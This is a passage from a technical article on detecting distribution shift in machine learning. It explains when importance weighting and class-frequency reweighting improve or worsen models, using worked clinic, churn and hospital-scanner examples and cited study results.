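The p(x) column is the same for all three causes, so unlabelled data could not separate them, but the other columns do. These numbers measure how far the distributions have moved. Finding how much each part of the shift reduces accuracy requires a separate calculation.

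To estimate the divergences, Maia Polo and colleagues pool the two labelled datasets, mark each example as source or target, and train a classifier to predict the mark. They use the classifier to estimate the density ratio, as users of importance weighting often do, and average the log ratio over held-out target examples to estimate the divergence. They do this for (x, y), x alone and y alone, then obtain the two conditional divergences by subtraction. If target labels are scarce but unlabelled inputs are plentiful, they suggest first training a classifier on the inputs alone and using its output as a one-number summary of x.

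The p-values come from recomputing each statistic on altered data in which the hypothesis is true:

- For p(x, y), p(x) and p(y), they shuffle the source and target marks among all held-out examples.
- For p(x|y), they shuffle the marks only among examples with the same label, so the class frequencies stay as they were. This requires discrete labels, or continuous labels grouped into bins.
- For p(y|x), they fit a model of the label given the input, replace each target label with a random draw from that model, and leave the inputs alone.

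With discrete labels, shuffling keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level. The false alarm rate of the p(y|x) test, however, can exceed that level by as much as the distance between the fitted model and the true conditional distribution. This distance is taken over all the held-out target labels jointly, so it grows with their number. In a large sample, a small flaw in the fitted model can make the test reject even when p(y|x) has not changed.

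In simulations with 2,500 examples in each set, the tests rejected the hypothesis of no shift about 5% of the time when nothing had changed, and almost always when the shift was large. Each test responded only to its own type of shift. Compared with existing methods, DetectShift had similar power to detect shifts in p(x) and p(y), and considerably more for the two conditional distributions. But for that comparison, Maia Polo and colleagues gave the p(y|x) tests the true conditional distribution instead of a fitted one, so the result doesn't show how well those tests work when the fit is poor.

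They also used the framework to choose a correction. The source was one collection of handwritten digits (MNIST), and the targets contained a growing share of images from another (USPS). The tests detected changes in p(x) and p(x|y) but not in p(y) or p(y|x), which suggested covariate shift. Importance weighting then improved a logistic regression trained on the source. Covariate shift was also plausible beforehand, since the same shape should represent the same digit in both collections.

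Maia Polo and colleagues applied their tests to Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, where the label was whether a consumer would be 30 days late on a payment in the next three months. At first, the growing shift was mostly in the inputs. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) made up a larger share of it. They suspect that banks' relief measures were the reason. A lender that had diagnosed covariate shift in 2019 would have needed to revise that diagnosis within months.

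### Comparing labels at the same inputs

The p(y|x) test is the harder of the two conditional tests because the inputs may differ as well. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out that an ordinary two-sample test on the pairs (x, y) may reject even when only the inputs have changed, which covariate shift allows.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that, when the inputs are continuous, no useful test of whether p(y|x) differs between source and target is possible without assumptions. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% for every pair of distributions with the same p(y|x), its power is at most 5% against every alternative. Roughly, this is because no two patients have exactly the same continuous measurements, so a difference in labels between similar patients could always come from p(y|x) varying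 sharply between neighbouring values of x rather than from a difference between source and target. A useful test needs an assumption that rules this out, such as that p(y|x) is smooth.

The clinic avoids the problem when its only input is cough, because it can compare many patients with the same value. Similarly, p(x|y) is easier to test when there are few classes, because the user can run an ordinary two-sample test within each class. Having many features still reduces the test's power, but it doesn't make a valid test impossible.

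Lee and colleagues offer two general ways to test whether p(y|x) is the same in the source and target data. One marks each example as source or target and tests whether the mark is independent of the label given the input. The other weights one sample by the ratio of input densities and then compares the joint distributions, which should match if p(y|x) is the same. This second method is the counterpart of the fit test for label shift, and it depends on the same estimated weights that importance weighting would use.

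They compared tests of both kinds on simulated data with ten features, where the outcome was 0.5 higher in one population than in the other for the same input. In one version, all inputs lay in a narrow range, so the density ratio was bounded. In the other, the two populations had different average inputs and the ratio had no upper limit. Three of the tests found the difference at these rates:

| Test | Bounded ratio, n = 500 | Bounded ratio, n = 2,000 | Unbounded ratio, n = 500 | Unbounded ratio, n = 2,000 |
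|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel comparison after weighting | 64% | 100% | 14% | 9% |
| Conformal rank test | 94% | >99% | 23% | 69% |
| Generalized covariance measure | 62% | 93% | 31% | 70% |

With the unbounded ratio and n = 500, the kernel test rejected almost as often when the outcomes didn't differ (13% of the time) as when they did (14%). The other two tests had false alarm rates near or below 5% but needed much more data than before. So a test of the covariate-shift assumption can be weakest when the inputs have shifted most, which is also when a user most wants to correct for the shift.

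The conformal rank test from *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) allows the labelled target sample to be much smaller than the source sample. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) adds tests at a chosen input value, which would suit a clinic that suspects a change only among its oldest patients.

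### How many target labels a test needs

A few labels are enough to distinguish between explanations with very different predictions. Among the clinic's coughing patients, the chance of flu is 31% if the booking rules are the cause and 80% if there is an outbreak. Suppose the clinic tests ten of these patients, chosen at random, and concludes that there is an outbreak if at least six have flu. It will be wrong about 5% of the time if the booking rules are the cause, and about 3% of the time if there is an outbreak.

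It helps to label the patients for whom the explanations' predictions differ most. Among patients without a cough, the predicted chances of flu are 3% and 20%, and the clinic would need to test about thirty of them to get similar error rates. It would need about twenty if it tested patients at random from the whole clinic and compared the share with flu to the predicted 17% and 50%.

For smaller differences, the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the difference. With both error rates at about 5%, and with the source rate of 31% known exactly, the clinic would need roughly:

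| Chance of flu in a coughing patient, compared with 31% | Labelled coughing patients needed |
|---|---|
| 80% (outbreak) | 10 |
| 50% (the point at which the diagnosis changes) | 70 |
| 16% (smoke) | 85 |
| 36% (a small change) | 960 |

If the source rate is also estimated from a sample of similar size, the last three numbers roughly double. These figures are for a single yes-or-no feature. A model with many features needs enough labels to compare similar inputs throughout the range it uses.

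Randomly chosen labels can also improve the estimate of prevalence. Vaz and colleagues average the share of positives among the labelled target patients with the estimate from the label-shift method, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected squared error. If the two are equally accurate, the average has an error about 30% smaller than that of either estimate alone. But the average makes sense only if label shift holds, so the clinic should first check that the two estimates agree.

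### How a test can mislead

The most common mistake is to treat a failure to reject as proof that nothing changed. Suppose three of the ten coughing patients have flu, as covariate shift predicts. The clinic can rule out an outbreak but not smoke, because the 95% confidence interval for the chance of flu runs from 7% to 65%, which includes the 16% expected with smoke.

The same mistake can lead to the wrong correction. Maia Polo and colleagues created label shifts in two image datasets and one dataset of product reviews, and these shifts also changed p(y|x). DetectShift detected the change in p(y|x), but the older tests they compared it with did not. Someone relying on the older tests would have seen that the inputs had changed, found no evidence that p(y|x) had changed, and chosen importance weighting for a label shift.

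A better approach is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) develops a test for differences above such a threshold, rather than a test of exact equality. To justify relying on an assumption, the user has to show that the difference is below the threshold. The clinic diagnoses flu when its probability exceeds 50%, so it mainly needs to know whether coughing patients' chance of flu is above that. If nine out of thirty coughing patients had flu, the confidence interval would run from 15% to 49%. The clinic could then keep the old rule for these patients, even though their chance of flu might have changed.

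A failure to reject is even less informative when the inputs are high-dimensional. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) lists high-dimensional inputs as one of the main remaining difficulties for tests of p(y|x). Replacing the inputs with the model's predictions restores some power but hides any change that the predictions don't reflect. If the clinic's model ignored fever, for example, a test on its predictions could not have found the fever rate that contradicted label shift.

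Running several tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, five tests at the 5% level can produce at least one false alarm up to 25% of the time, and a clinic that runs all five every month should expect about three false alarms a year. For data that arrive in batches, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest standard corrections for multiple testing. The simplest is to run each of the five tests at the 1% level, but this reduces power. With ten labelled coughing patients, the clinic would then need eight cases of flu to reject covariate shift, and it would miss a real outbreak 32% of the time instead of 3%. Stricter tests therefore fail to reject more often, which is more dangerous if the clinic takes a failure to reject as support for an assumption.

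All of these calculations also require labels from a fair sample. For a test of p(y|x), the clinic may choose patients by their recorded inputs, such as testing only those who cough, but not by anything else related to the label. Suppose the booking rules are the only change, but doctors order tests when they suspect flu, and a coughing patient with flu is four times as likely to be tested as one without. The share of flu among the tested coughing patients would then be 64% instead of 31%, and the rule of six out of ten would wrongly indicate an outbreak 73% of the time. Collecting more labels this way would make the clinic more confident in the wrong conclusion.

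Selection by inputs can also invalidate a test of p(x|y). If the clinic tests only patients who cough, every labelled flu case will have a cough, compared with 80% in the source. The test would then reject label shift even during an outbreak. To test both assumptions, the clinic should label a random sample of all its patients, or record each patient's chance of being chosen and weight the results accordingly.

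## When importance weighting by inputs makes a model or its evaluation worse

A clinic might choose importance weighting because it has no target labels, or because a test found no change in p(y|x). If p(y|x) has in fact changed, the weighted loss is biased, and collecting more data won't remove the bias. Even if p(y|x) is the same, the weighted loss is right on average but can vary so much from sample to sample that the uncorrected model does better.

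### What the weighted loss measures when p(y|x) has changed

Importance weighting replaces p_s(x) with p_t(x) and leaves p_s(y|x) as it was. The weighted source loss is therefore the loss in an imaginary population with the joint distribution p_t(x) · p_s(y|x), which combines the target's inputs with the source's labelling. For a model f, let

L_s(x) = Σ_y p_s(y|x) · loss(f(x), y)

be the expected loss at input x under the source's label probabilities, and let L_t(x) be the same sum with p_t(y|x). The weighted source loss is the average of L_s(x) over the target inputs, and the true target loss is the average of L_t(x) over the same inputs. The difference between them is

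bias = average over p_t(x) of [L_s(x) − L_t(x)]

With two classes, the term in brackets equals

[p_s(1|x) − p_t(1|x)] · [loss(f(x), 1) − loss(f(x), 0)]

In the cough example, the unchanged rule predicts "no flu" for everyone, so the second bracket is 1 for every patient. During an outbreak, the bias is 0.5 × (0.31 − 0.80) + 0.5 × (0.03 − 0.20) ≈ −0.33, so the clinic would estimate an error of 17% when the true error is 50%. The clinic could not detect this from the confidence interval around the weighted estimate. With 1,000 labelled source patients, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 20%.

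The weighted estimates match the truth only if the booking rules are the cause:

| | Unchanged rule: nobody has flu | Label-shift rule: everyone who coughs has flu |
|---|---|---|
| Source error, unweighted | 10% | 20% |
| Source error, weighted | 17% | 36% |
| True error, new booking rules | 17% | 36% |
| True error, outbreak | 50% | 20% |
| True error, smoke | 10% | 44% |

Kimura and Hino describe importance-weighted cross-validation, which chooses between models by weighting their losses on held-out source data. The proof that it works relies on the same substitution of p_t(y|x) for p_s(y|x), so in an outbreak the method would also select the rule with 50% error over the one with 20%.

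In the smoke case, the clinic would have estimated the unchanged rule's error correctly, at 10%, without weighting. For the label-shift rule, the weighted estimate is too low but closer to the truth than the unweighted one. Weighting can therefore improve the evaluation of one model and worsen that of another on the same data.

The same bias affects training. A model flexible enough to fit every input separately, like the clinic's, learns p_s(y|x) with or without weights. A more limited model can only fit some inputs better by fitting others worse, and the weights change which inputs it fits better. If the clinic's model had to give every patient the same chance of flu, unweighted training would set it to 10% and weighted training to 17%. If smoke is the cause, flu prevalence is still 10%, so the weights make the model worse.

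### A churn model with two causes of the same shift

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this bias on real records in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will churn, or not renew. Labels arrive weeks late, so the operator has labels for a reference batch from an earlier period but not for the current batch, and wants to know the model's F1 score on the current batch. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged users who churn, with recall, the share of churners the model flags.

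Leest and colleagues created three kinds of current batch. For a change in behaviour, they sampled less active users more often. For a failed join, they set the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows, as happens when a database cannot match users to their listening records. The third batch had both problems. They then compared three estimates of F1:

- No correction assumes that F1 is the same as in the reference batch.
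- Importance weighting gives more weight to reference users who resemble current ones.
- Optimal transport pairs each current user with a reference user, at the lowest total distance between their features, and gives the current user the reference user's label. It assumes that the recorded features have moved while the outcomes have stayed the same.

The mean absolute errors over 30 draws were:

| Cause of the shift | No correction | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
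|---|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A simplified example shows why the ranking reverses. Suppose 20% of reference users are inactive. Half of the inactive users and 5% of the active users churn, so overall churn is 14%. The model flags everyone with no recorded activity, which gives an F1 of 0.59. In the current batch, 60% of users have no recorded activity.

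If users have really become less active, churn rises to 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%, and F1 rises to 0.65. Importance weighting estimates both correctly, because an inactive user is as likely to churn as before. Optimal transport keeps the reference labels, so it leaves churn at 14% and estimates F1 at 0.32.

If the join has failed for half of the users, actual churn is still 14%. The users with no recorded activity now include many active listeners, so only 20% of the group churns. F1 falls to 0.32, which matches the optimal transport estimate. Importance weighting treats all these users as inactive and estimates 0.65, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.59. The relation between real activity and churn has not changed, but the model uses recorded activity, whose relation to churn has changed.

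When both changes occurred together, each method reproduced only one of them and did worse than no correction. Making no correction worked better here than under either change alone, probably because the two changes moved F1 in opposite directions, as they do in the simplified example, but an operator cannot count on changes offsetting each other.

These results come from one dataset, and the change in behaviour satisfied covariate shift by design. In wider tests, Leest and colleagues added data faults to fifteen datasets whose populations already differed between the two batches. They reported average errors for 30 combinations of data source, accuracy measure and type of fault. Importance weighting had a smaller error than no correction in 26 combinations, tied in one, and had a larger error in three, all of which concerned F1. When the churn model used stale activity data, weighting raised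 the error in estimated F1 from 0.11 to 0.17 but lowered the error in estimated accuracy from 0.13 to 0.05. Weighting on partly corrupted inputs was usually better than no correction when the population had also changed.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault in the reference data before weighting. For a failed join, the operator blanks out the same share of rows there, then computes weights only from features that the fault did not affect. On churn records with missing data, this reduced the error in estimated F1 from 0.099 with ordinary weighting to 0.068. The method removes bias from recording faults that the operator has logged, but it doesn't help if users with the same true features have started to behave differently.

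### The price of weighting when covariate shift is true

Even when p(y|x) has not changed, weighting makes an estimate depend more on some examples than on others, which increases its variance. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, define it as a share of the n source examples:

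effective share = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ wᵢ²)

The effective sample size, as a share of the source sample size, is 100% when all weights are equal. In a large sample with the true weights, this share approaches 1 divided by the source average of w(x)². In the earlier example with two age groups, 80% of source patients had a weight of 0.5 and 20% had a weight of 3. The share is 1 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9) = 50%, so 1,000 source patients provide about as much information as 500 target patients.

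The effective share can fall sharply when many features shift slightly. Maia Polo and Vicente show that it equals exp(−dλ²) for d independent, normally distributed features whose means all shift by λ standard deviations. If each mean shifts by half a standard deviation, the share is 78% with one feature, 8% with ten and 0.7% with twenty. With twenty features, a source of 10,000 examples would have an effective size of about 67.

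Features that have nothing to do with the label can still make an importance-weighted model worse if their distribution shifts. In a simulation where only one feature affected the label, Maia Polo and Vicente trained decision trees on a million examples using the true weights. The trees' error still rose with the number of irrelevant features that had shifted.

They then created covariate shifts in ten real datasets, adding noise features where needed to reach at least 32 features. They held the effective share below 1%, which in most datasets meant fewer than about 40 of some 4,000 training examples. They selected the simulated shifts on which trees trained on source data did worst relative to trees trained on target data, so that a good correction had plenty of room to help. Each dataset provided one regression and one classification task. In 19 of the 20 tasks, training with the true weights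 gave a higher average error than training without weights. In the other task, weighting halved the error.

Estimated weights did better than the true ones in 19 of the 20 tasks, probably because the estimation method avoided extreme values. But they still did worse than using no weights in 18 tasks. When Maia Polo and Vicente selected the features most informative about the label and then estimated weights from those, the error was lower in 15 tasks than with no correction. They didn't test the selected features without weights, so some of that gain may come from the selection itself.

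Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*. They train a network to compress the inputs into a few features z that predict the label, then weight by p_t(z)/p_s(z). Differences that are irrelevant to the label no longer affect the weights. Across six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. It reduces variance but requires z to keep all the information in x about the label. Otherwise, p(y|z) can differ between source and target even though p(y|x) is the same, and the bias returns.

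### When the source hardly covers the target

Poor overlap is the extreme case of uneven weights. Suppose infants make up 0.1% of source patients and 10% of target patients. Each infant in the source then has a weight of 100, and the effective share is about 9%. In a source sample of 1,000, the clinic should expect one infant and has a 37% chance of getting none.

Suppose also that the model errs on 40% of infants and 5% of other patients. The true target error is 8.5%. If the sample has no infants, all the weights are equal, and the clinic would estimate an error of 5% after rescaling them. The effective share computed from the sample would be 100%, which would look reassuring. Maia Polo and Vicente's theory relies on the computed share being close to its true value, so a user should also compare the ranges of the source and target inputs directly.

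Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which several versions of the weighted loss consistently underestimated the target error. One reason may be that the samples missed rare cases with large weights.

### When training gains nothing from weights

A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and label. Under covariate shift, that setting is best for every mix of inputs, so there is no need to give more weight to inputs that are common in the target. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) notes that unweighted training then finds the model with the lowest target loss, given enough data. Weighting therefore adds variance without any benefit.

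Importance weights can help when a model is misspecified. A straight line fitted to a curved relation, for example, can be accurate only over part of the range, and the weights move that part to where the target inputs lie. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023) conclude in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that misspecified models need weights to find the best approximation for the target, even when the models are nonparametric, meaning that they have no fixed number of parameters. Recent results suggest that well-specified nonparametric models may not need weights.

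In a simulation from *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), weighting under covariate shift improved a quadratic model but made no difference to a cubic model that could match the data. Under label shift, both models had higher error without the correction, because p(y|x) had changed and even a correctly specified model had learned the wrong relation.

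In *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, Kato and Kawarazaki (2019) test for misspecification by fitting a linear model with and without importance weights and checking whether the coefficients differ. If they do, the model is misspecified and the weights matter. If the test finds no difference, the user has little reason to weight, although the model may still be misspecified in a way that doesn't affect the comparison. Both fits use only source labels, so the test can't detect a change in p(y|x).

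The exemption applies only to training. Evaluating a model on the target still requires weights, because even a perfect model's average loss changes when the mix of easy and hard cases changes.

### Shrinking and averaging the weights

Defenders of importance weighting usually respond to its variance by making the weights less extreme. One method replaces w(x) with w(x)^λ, where λ = 0 gives no weighting and λ = 1 gives full weighting. In the example with two age groups, λ = 0.5 changes the weights from 0.5 and 3 to about 0.71 and 1.73 and raises the effective share from 50% to 83%. But older patients then make up 38% of the weighted sample, compared with 60% of the target, and the estimated error is 10.7%, between the unweighted estimate of 8% and the true target error of 14%.

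Kimura and Hino describe another version, relative weighting, which divides p_t(x) by a mixture of p_s(x) and p_t(x). With an equal mixture, no weight can exceed 2. A user can also cap the largest weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this reduces variability but generally biases the estimated target loss. All these methods accept some bias from incomplete correction in exchange for lower variance.

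The best λ depends on things the user doesn't know, such as how badly the model is misspecified. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) therefore avoid choosing one in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. They fit linear models with λ = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and combine their predictions. They choose the mixture by measuring how far its predictions on target inputs are from those of the fully weighted model and adding a penalty for variance. In large samples, the mixture does as well as the best possible combination if the model is misspecified. If the model is correctly specified, a version with a growing penalty relies almost entirely on models fitted with little or no importance weighting.

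They tested this version by predicting birth weights in the United States, with births from 2016 as the source and births from 2024 as the target. In each of 1,000 runs, they recorded how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in that run. The averages, in hundredths of a square kilogram, were:

| Labelled source births | Unweighted | Fully weighted | Capped weights | Model averaging |
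|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 150 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and capping the top tenth of the weights hardly helped. The disadvantage shrank as the sample grew, as one would expect if variance was the main cause. Model averaging did best throughout, though the differences were small in absolute terms.

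Shrinkage and averaging address only the variance. Zhang and colleagues assume that p(y|x) is fixed, and their criterion uses the fully weighted model as its reference for the target, which is wrong if p(y|x) has changed. A smaller λ may then reduce the harm, as it would in the smoke example, but the user cannot learn this from the unlabelled data. Correcting the bias requires outside knowledge or target labels, and a user who has target labels can also learn weights directly from them.

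### Treating part of the shift as random

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) give a different reply in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, one that allows p(y|x) to change in a limited way. They divide the shift into two steps. A systematic step changes the distribution of some features, as when a hospital specialises in older patients. A random step then makes many small groups of patients, defined by both inputs and outcomes, slightly more or less common. It can represent referral habits and other local accidents that favour no particular direction. They write the ratio of target to source as

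p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = w_D(x_D) · W_j / W̄

where D is the set of features that shift systematically, W_j is a random factor for the small group j that contains (x, y), and W̄ is the average of these factors. The random factor changes p(y|x) as well as p(x).

Ordinary importance weights are meant to correct for both steps. But they fit random fluctuations in the inputs, which adds variance, and leave the random changes in the labels uncorrected. Jin and Rothenhäusler use weights only for the features in D. For the random step, they pool source and target data and widen their confidence intervals.

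Suppose the shift is entirely random and the user wants the average outcome in the target. The method fits a model of the outcome on source data and averages its predictions over both populations. It gives the source predictions a share

α = (1/n_t) / (1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t)

and the target predictions the rest, then adds the average source residual to correct for errors in the model. Here n_s and n_t are the sample sizes, and δ² measures the strength of the random shift. With 1,000 examples from each population and δ² = 0.004, α is one sixth. The source average is then worth only 1 / (0.001 + 0.004) = 200 target examples, and no amount of extra source data could raise that above 250.

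The user can estimate δ² without target labels because the model assumes that the random step disturbs inputs and outcomes equally. If the features outside D differ between the populations by more than sampling error can explain, the excess gives an estimate of δ².

Jin and Rothenhäusler tested the method on two collections of experiments repeated at many sites and on incomes across US states. They treated one site as the source and another as the target, and hid the target outcomes until the evaluation. Their estimates generally had smaller errors than those from two standard weighting methods (up to 40% smaller for one hypothesis), and their intervals contained the target value more often. For several states, including California and New York, the intervals still missed the target value too often. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that outcomes may have shifted more than inputs in those states,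 which would contradict the assumption behind the estimate of δ².

Hybrid weighting therefore reduces the variance from fitting noise, but it treats changes in p(y|x) only as a source of uncertainty. Its estimates are unbiased on average over many possible targets but can be biased for the user's own target. An outbreak moves p(y|x) in a definite direction. If the clinic treated its higher cough rate as a random shift, it would estimate a flu prevalence between the source's 10% and the 17% from full weighting. Its confidence interval would be much wider than before, but the estimate would still be far below the true 50%.

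## When reweighting by class frequency makes a classifier worse

Prior reweighting is exact when p(x|y) stays fixed, and Lipton and colleagues call their confusion-matrix version "one of the first things to try" even when p(x|y) changes. This is good advice for some shifts, but in others the user mistakes a change in the inputs within a class for a change in how common the class is, and the correction moves the model's probabilities in the wrong direction.

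### What the confusion-matrix estimate returns

The estimate assumes that the classifier flags the same share of each class in the target as in the source. This assumption is slightly weaker than label shift, because p(x|y) may change as long as these shares stay the same.

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and its detector flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, or 24% of all patients. The hospital then installs a new scanner that leaves a shadow on some images. Prevalence is still 20% and the detector still flags 80% of the ill, but it now flags 20% of the healthy, so the total rises to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The hospital has no new labels, so it uses the old rates and estimates a prevalence of (0.32 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 31%. The class ratios are 1.57 for ill and 0.86 for healthy, so prior reweighting multiplies every patient's predicted odds of disease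 by 1.83.

In general, let t and f be the shares of ill and healthy patients that the detector flags in the source, t′ and f′ the same shares in the target, and π the true target prevalence. Substituting the true flagged share into the estimate gives

estimate − π = [π(t′ − t) + (1 − π)(f′ − f)] / (t − f)

which in the example is 0.8 × 0.10 / 0.70, or 11 percentage points. With more classes, the estimated ratios are C⁻¹C′w instead of w, where C′ is the confusion matrix recalculated with the target's within-class rates.

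The sample size does not appear in the formula, so more target data cannot remove the error. If the disease is rare, the formula gives nearly all the weight to healthy patients. With a true prevalence of 1%, the same scanner would raise the estimate to 15%, whereas a 10-point fall in sensitivity (the share of ill patients flagged) would lower it by only 0.14 points. The estimate can even move in the wrong direction. If prevalence had halved to 10% when the scanner arrived, the hospital would have estimated a rise to 23%.

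A small difference between t and f magnifies any error in the rates. In tests where label shift held exactly, González and colleagues found that the difference was below 0.05 in 46 of this estimate's 100 largest errors. The largest errors came from training sets with only 2% of examples in one class, which leave too few cases to measure that class's rate. Lipton and colleagues protect against such noise by setting all ratios to 1 when the confusion matrix is nearly impossible to invert. This safeguard would not help with the scanner, because the difference there is 0.70.

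### What the wrong ratios do to predictions

Suppose the detector sorts patients into three groups by score and flags only the highest. The shadow makes one healthy patient in seven look, to the detector, just like an ill one. This produces the false positive rate above, since 6/7 × 10% + 1/7 × 80% = 20%. Per 1,000 patients:

| | High score | Borderline | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 30 | 10 |
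| Healthy, old scanner | 80 | 40 | 680 |
| Healthy, new scanner | 160 | 51 | 589 |
| Detector's probability of disease | 67% | 43% | 1% |
| Probability after prior reweighting | 79% | 58% | 3% |
| True probability with the new scanner | 50% | 37% | 2% |

In the high and borderline groups, the true probability of disease has fallen, but the correction raises the estimated probability. If the hospital flags everyone above 50%, it will now also flag the borderline group. The scanner had already increased the error rate from 12% to 20%, and the correction increases it to 22%. The correction catches 30 of the 40 cases that the detector was missing, but adds 51 false alarms to the existing 160. A hospital that cares much more about missed cases than false alarms might accept that trade, but it could have made the same trade deliberately by lowering the threshold.

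If prevalence had really risen to 31% and the scanner had not changed, the three groups would have had exactly the same sizes as they did. The hospital would have made the same correction, and its error would have fallen from 13% to 12%. It could not have used any test on the scores to tell whether prevalence or the scanner had changed.

### Estimating the frequencies by maximum likelihood

The EM method of Saerens and colleagues uses the detector's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. It finds the class ratios under which the target inputs are most likely. Under label shift, p_t(x) = p_s(x) · Σ_y w(y) p_s(y|x), and p_s(x) does not depend on the ratios, so the method maximises

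average over target inputs of log Σ_y w(y) f_y(x)

where f_y(x) is the model's source probability for class y. The ratios must be non-negative and imply frequencies that sum to one. EM climbs towards this maximum by alternately correcting the predictions with its current frequencies and averaging them to get new ones.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues) notes that the objective is concave, so other optimisers can find the same solution. For the hospital with the new scanner, the estimated prevalence rises from 20% to 26%, 29%, 30% and 31%, then settles at 31.4%. This is the same wrong answer as before, because the scores match those of a real rise in prevalence.

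EM also needs good probabilities. Suppose two classes are equally common in the source, and a classifier picks the right class with probability a but always reports a confidence of c. If the first class has a share α of the target, a formula from Garg and colleagues implies that the estimate of α is off by

(1 − 2α)(a − c) / (1 − 2c)

A classifier that is right 80% of the time but assigns its predictions 95% probability would give an estimate of 77% for a class whose true share, α, is 90%. The error in this example is proportional to 1 − 2α, so miscalibration causes the largest errors when the class frequencies have changed a lot.

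Garg and colleagues prove that, under label shift, EM converges to the true ratios if the classifier can distinguish the classes and is canonically calibrated. Canonical calibration means that, among source examples given the same full set of probabilities, each class occurs with its predicted frequency. Calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough. In practice, they rescale a network's raw scores by a common factor and add a constant for each class, fitting both on held-out source data. EM's mean squared error was then 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion-matrix method, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the difference to the information lost when the confusion matrix reduces each set of probabilities to a single decision.

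Zhang and colleagues point out that the original EM paper mentioned the need for reasonably accurate probabilities, but later work rarely does. Some other estimators also require them. In simulations from *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), several methods had larger errors and less reliable intervals as miscalibration grew.

Calibration on source data does not protect against a change of scanner, since the hospital's detector was perfectly calibrated on the old one. Using the detector's probabilities instead of only its yes-or-no flags can even make the prevalence estimate worse. Suppose a different scanner moves 120 healthy patients per 1,000 from the low group to the borderline group and changes nothing else. The detector still flags 24% of patients, so the confusion-matrix method correctly estimates a prevalence of 20%. EM also uses the size of the borderline group,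 which has grown, and estimates 31%. If the hospital corrected with this estimate, it would flag the whole borderline group, and its error would rise from 12% to 25%.

### What theory proves when label shift is only approximate

Saerens and colleagues observed in their experiments that EM seemed more robust than the confusion matrix. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves a form of robustness for maximum-likelihood estimates, which include EM's. Suppose a share λ of the target inputs comes from some arbitrary distribution and the rest satisfy label shift. If the model gives the exact source probabilities, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

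C · (total error in the class frequencies)² ≤ λ + [k log(n/k) + ξ] / n

Here k is the number of classes, n is the number of target inputs, and the total error is the sum of the absolute errors over the classes. The true frequencies are the class frequencies among the uncontaminated inputs. C is a positive constant that depends on the class distributions and is smaller when those distributions are hard to tell apart.

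The bound holds whatever the contaminating inputs look like, so a few strange images cannot ruin the estimate. Lecestre also covers the case where every class has changed a little. If the estimate uses the source's class distributions directly, a measure of their distance from the target's replaces λ.

The second term shrinks as the sample grows, but λ does not. Lecestre regards contamination as harmless when it is small compared with the second term. With two classes, and without ξ, that term is about 1.2% for 1,000 target inputs and 0.02% for 100,000. A hospital with more data therefore has less reason to ignore a small violation of label shift, because sampling noise no longer outweighs it. In the first scanner example, the healthy patients who look ill make up 11% of the target, so the theorem does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

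The theorem describes how the error grows but gives no useful limit on its size. With the constants in Lecestre's proof and two classes, the sampling term alone makes the bound uninformative unless there are more than 100 million target inputs. Constants this large usually reflect the method of proof, and the estimator may do much better in practice. Lecestre takes the result as support for what Saerens and colleagues observed, but provides no comparable analysis of the confusion-matrix method. The second scanner shows that EM can do worse than that method.

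### Book reviews and camera reviews

Most experiments with these estimators simulate label shift, and *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that few have examined covariate shift. González and colleagues tested the estimators under changes in p(x|y). They trained classifiers on 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics, then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500 with a different mix of products. People praise novels and cameras in different words, so changing the mix changes the wording of positive reviews.

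When half of the training reviews were positive, the average errors in the estimated share, in percentage points, included:

| Increase in the share of book reviews | True positive share | Counting the classifier's predictions | Confusion matrix | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| None | 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 points | 50% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 50 points | 75% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
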